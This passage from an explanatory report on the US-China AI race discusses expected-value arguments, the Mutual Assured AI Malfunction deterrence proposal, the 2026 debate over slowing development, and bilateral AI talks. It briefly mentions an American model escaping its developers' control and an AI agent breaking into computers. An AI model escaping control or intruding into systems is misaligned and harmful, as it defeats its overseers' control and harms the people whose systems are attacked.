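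Their case depends more on whether the United States can influence China's choice. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that China has a 90% chance of racing if the United States races and a 50% chance if it holds back. With the lower score for a shared race, the expected results for the United States are:

- Race: (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 4) = 1.3.
- Hold back: (0.5 × 0) + (0.5 × 3) = 1.5.

Holding back is slightly better than racing. If it reduced the chance that China races only to 70%, it would score 0.9, and racing would be better. With these scores, holding back is worthwhile only if it lowers that chance by more than 33 percentage points. The numbers are not evidence of how China would act, but they show that the two sides of the debate need to argue about how much holding back would lower the chance that China races.

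Rendall and colleagues think American talk of a race could make China more likely to join one, even if it isn't racing now. Chinese officials who hear that the winner will dominate the world, and see the United States restricting China's access to chips, may decide that they need their own AGI programme. If they fund one and keep it secret, US analysts will take it as proof that they were right about the race.

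American speeches may also have had little effect on China's plans. Chinese leaders had their own reasons to want to lead in AI long before Trump began talking about winning, and nobody has measured how much the speeches have changed their plans.

### Could the threat of sabotage prevent a race?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that governments deter each other from seeking dominance through AI. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

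A government that saw a rival seeking dominance would try to disrupt the rival's project. It could begin with covert cyberattacks on the training of new models and, if those failed, physically attack data centres. If every government expected this response, none would have much reason to seek dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors fear that without this deterrent, officials might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind. That fear is plausible, since some of the security practitioners surveyed in 2026 would accept a risk that high.

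The threat works only if the other side believes it. Suppose that being dominated would cost a country 100 units, and that sabotage would cost it 10, including the risk of war. Suppose also that sabotage has a 50% chance of stopping the project. If *p* is the probability that the project would otherwise bring dominance, sabotage is worthwhile when

*p* × 0.5 × 100 > 10, or *p* > 20%.

A government that puts *p* at 5% won't act, so its rival has little to fear. If the rival spreads its computers over many hidden sites and the chance of success falls to 20%, the government will act only if *p* exceeds 50%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why deterrence depends on what governments expect from AGI. Deterrence may fail while most officials still think AGI is far off.

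Critics object that governments may not agree on what counts as a bid for dominance, because a data centre looks the same from outside whether it is training a chatbot or the first superintelligence. They also argue that cyberattacks might only delay a project with good backups, and that physical attacks between nuclear-armed countries would be extremely dangerous. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over work that looks harmless, although they think one might risk war if it could see an intelligence explosion under way.

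The proposal could also encourage the behaviour it is meant to prevent, because a country that fears sabotage has a reason to hide its data centres and finish quickly. Supporters can answer that governments will consider sabotage with or without a written doctrine, so making the limits clear in advance is better. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that carefully designed deterrence may help, but they emphasise cooperation more.

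### The 2026 dispute over slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (quoted in MeriTalk). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported slowing down.

Amodei was still worried about China when he proposed slowing AI development. He asked for tighter chip controls and action against Chinese companies that train their models to imitate American ones, according to Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), a Russian state media report based on China's Global Times. He also told CBS News that the hardest problem with his proposal was what to do if China didn't slow down. His position is close to Aschenbrenner's idea of using a lead to work on safety, because tighter controls would lengthen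 the US lead and slower development would use some of it.

The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, replied on 23 September that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". The phrase exaggerates what Amodei was asking for, because a slowdown would postpone some improvements but leave the Pentagon with all its existing AI. But Stanley had a point about "unilateral", since an agreement among US companies would still be one-sided if Chinese companies carried on as before.

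A three-month pause would use up between a quarter and half of the US lead if Michael's estimate of six to 12 months is right, but at most a quarter of the lead Trump claimed. If Trump is right, the United States could pause more easily than his own officials suggest. But he told reporters after a summit with Xi Jinping in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

Congress was divided. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to pause the development of advanced AI until safeguards were in place, and urged Trump and Xi to negotiate an international pause. House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the country lose its advantage over China. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, warned that if an AI escaped control, it could damage the Pentagon's systems as easily as anyone else's.

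Jay Clayton, who would soon head the Super Intelligence Force, rejected a pause on 30 September. He argued that existing laws could deal with harm from AI and compared the technology to aviation, where the government had promoted both the industry and safety (Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*). The comparison doesn't help him much, because federal regulators must certify an airliner before it carries passengers, whereas the government's tests of new AI models are voluntary.

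A few days later, Clayton made the race argument more fully, saying that being second would increase the risks from adversaries while being first would make them easier to address (Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026)). That is true of some risks, such as a Chinese cyber weapon that only a better US model could stop, but not of the risk that an American model escapes its developers' control, which becomes more likely if they hurry. After the force's first meeting, he said the country must "lead responsibly" and named Russia, Iran and North Korea as competitors as well as China (Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*), so an agreement with Beijing alone would not remove his objection to slowing down.

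Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms expert quoted by the Global Times, suspected that both US officials and US companies wanted to stop China from catching up. He said no company would really slow down, because each wanted the others to do so. His comment suggests that American restraint might not reassure China unless Chinese experts could verify it.

### What have the US-China talks achieved?

At the September summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to discuss AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would take place by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important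 pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026). But on 29 September, Trump said he didn't want to work with Xi on governing AI, according to Cybernews.

The announcement gave no starting date for the incident channel and did not specify which incidents the governments would report or what they would tell each other, as the Greek technology site InfoCom pointed out. In interviews for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said an AI agent that broke into computers in either country would be a likely trigger, and Kyle Chan of Brookings said he expected a focus on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

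Triolo also pointed out that neither government can pass on a warning it hasn't received, so each first needs a system that requires its own AI companies to report serious incidents. US reporting is still largely voluntary. To survive, the channel would also have to protect sensitive information, since a useful warning might reveal how a company's model works or how someone broke into it.

By 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the dialogue as established. He expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sharing tests would be a modest form of the cooperation Rendall and colleagues recommend. They argue that each country benefits if the other learns to control its AI, and note that the United States shared information with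 the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's dangers and keep it under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. China's account mentioned no pause, no limit on training and no agreed way for either country to check what the other was building.

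The US rule on rented chips took effect the same day, and China's Commerce Ministry had already threatened countermeasures. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that China's account didn't mention chip controls. The two presidents plan to meet again in Miami in December, a few weeks before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). If the truce collapses, the AI talks may well collapse too, because both depend heavily on the relationship between the two men.
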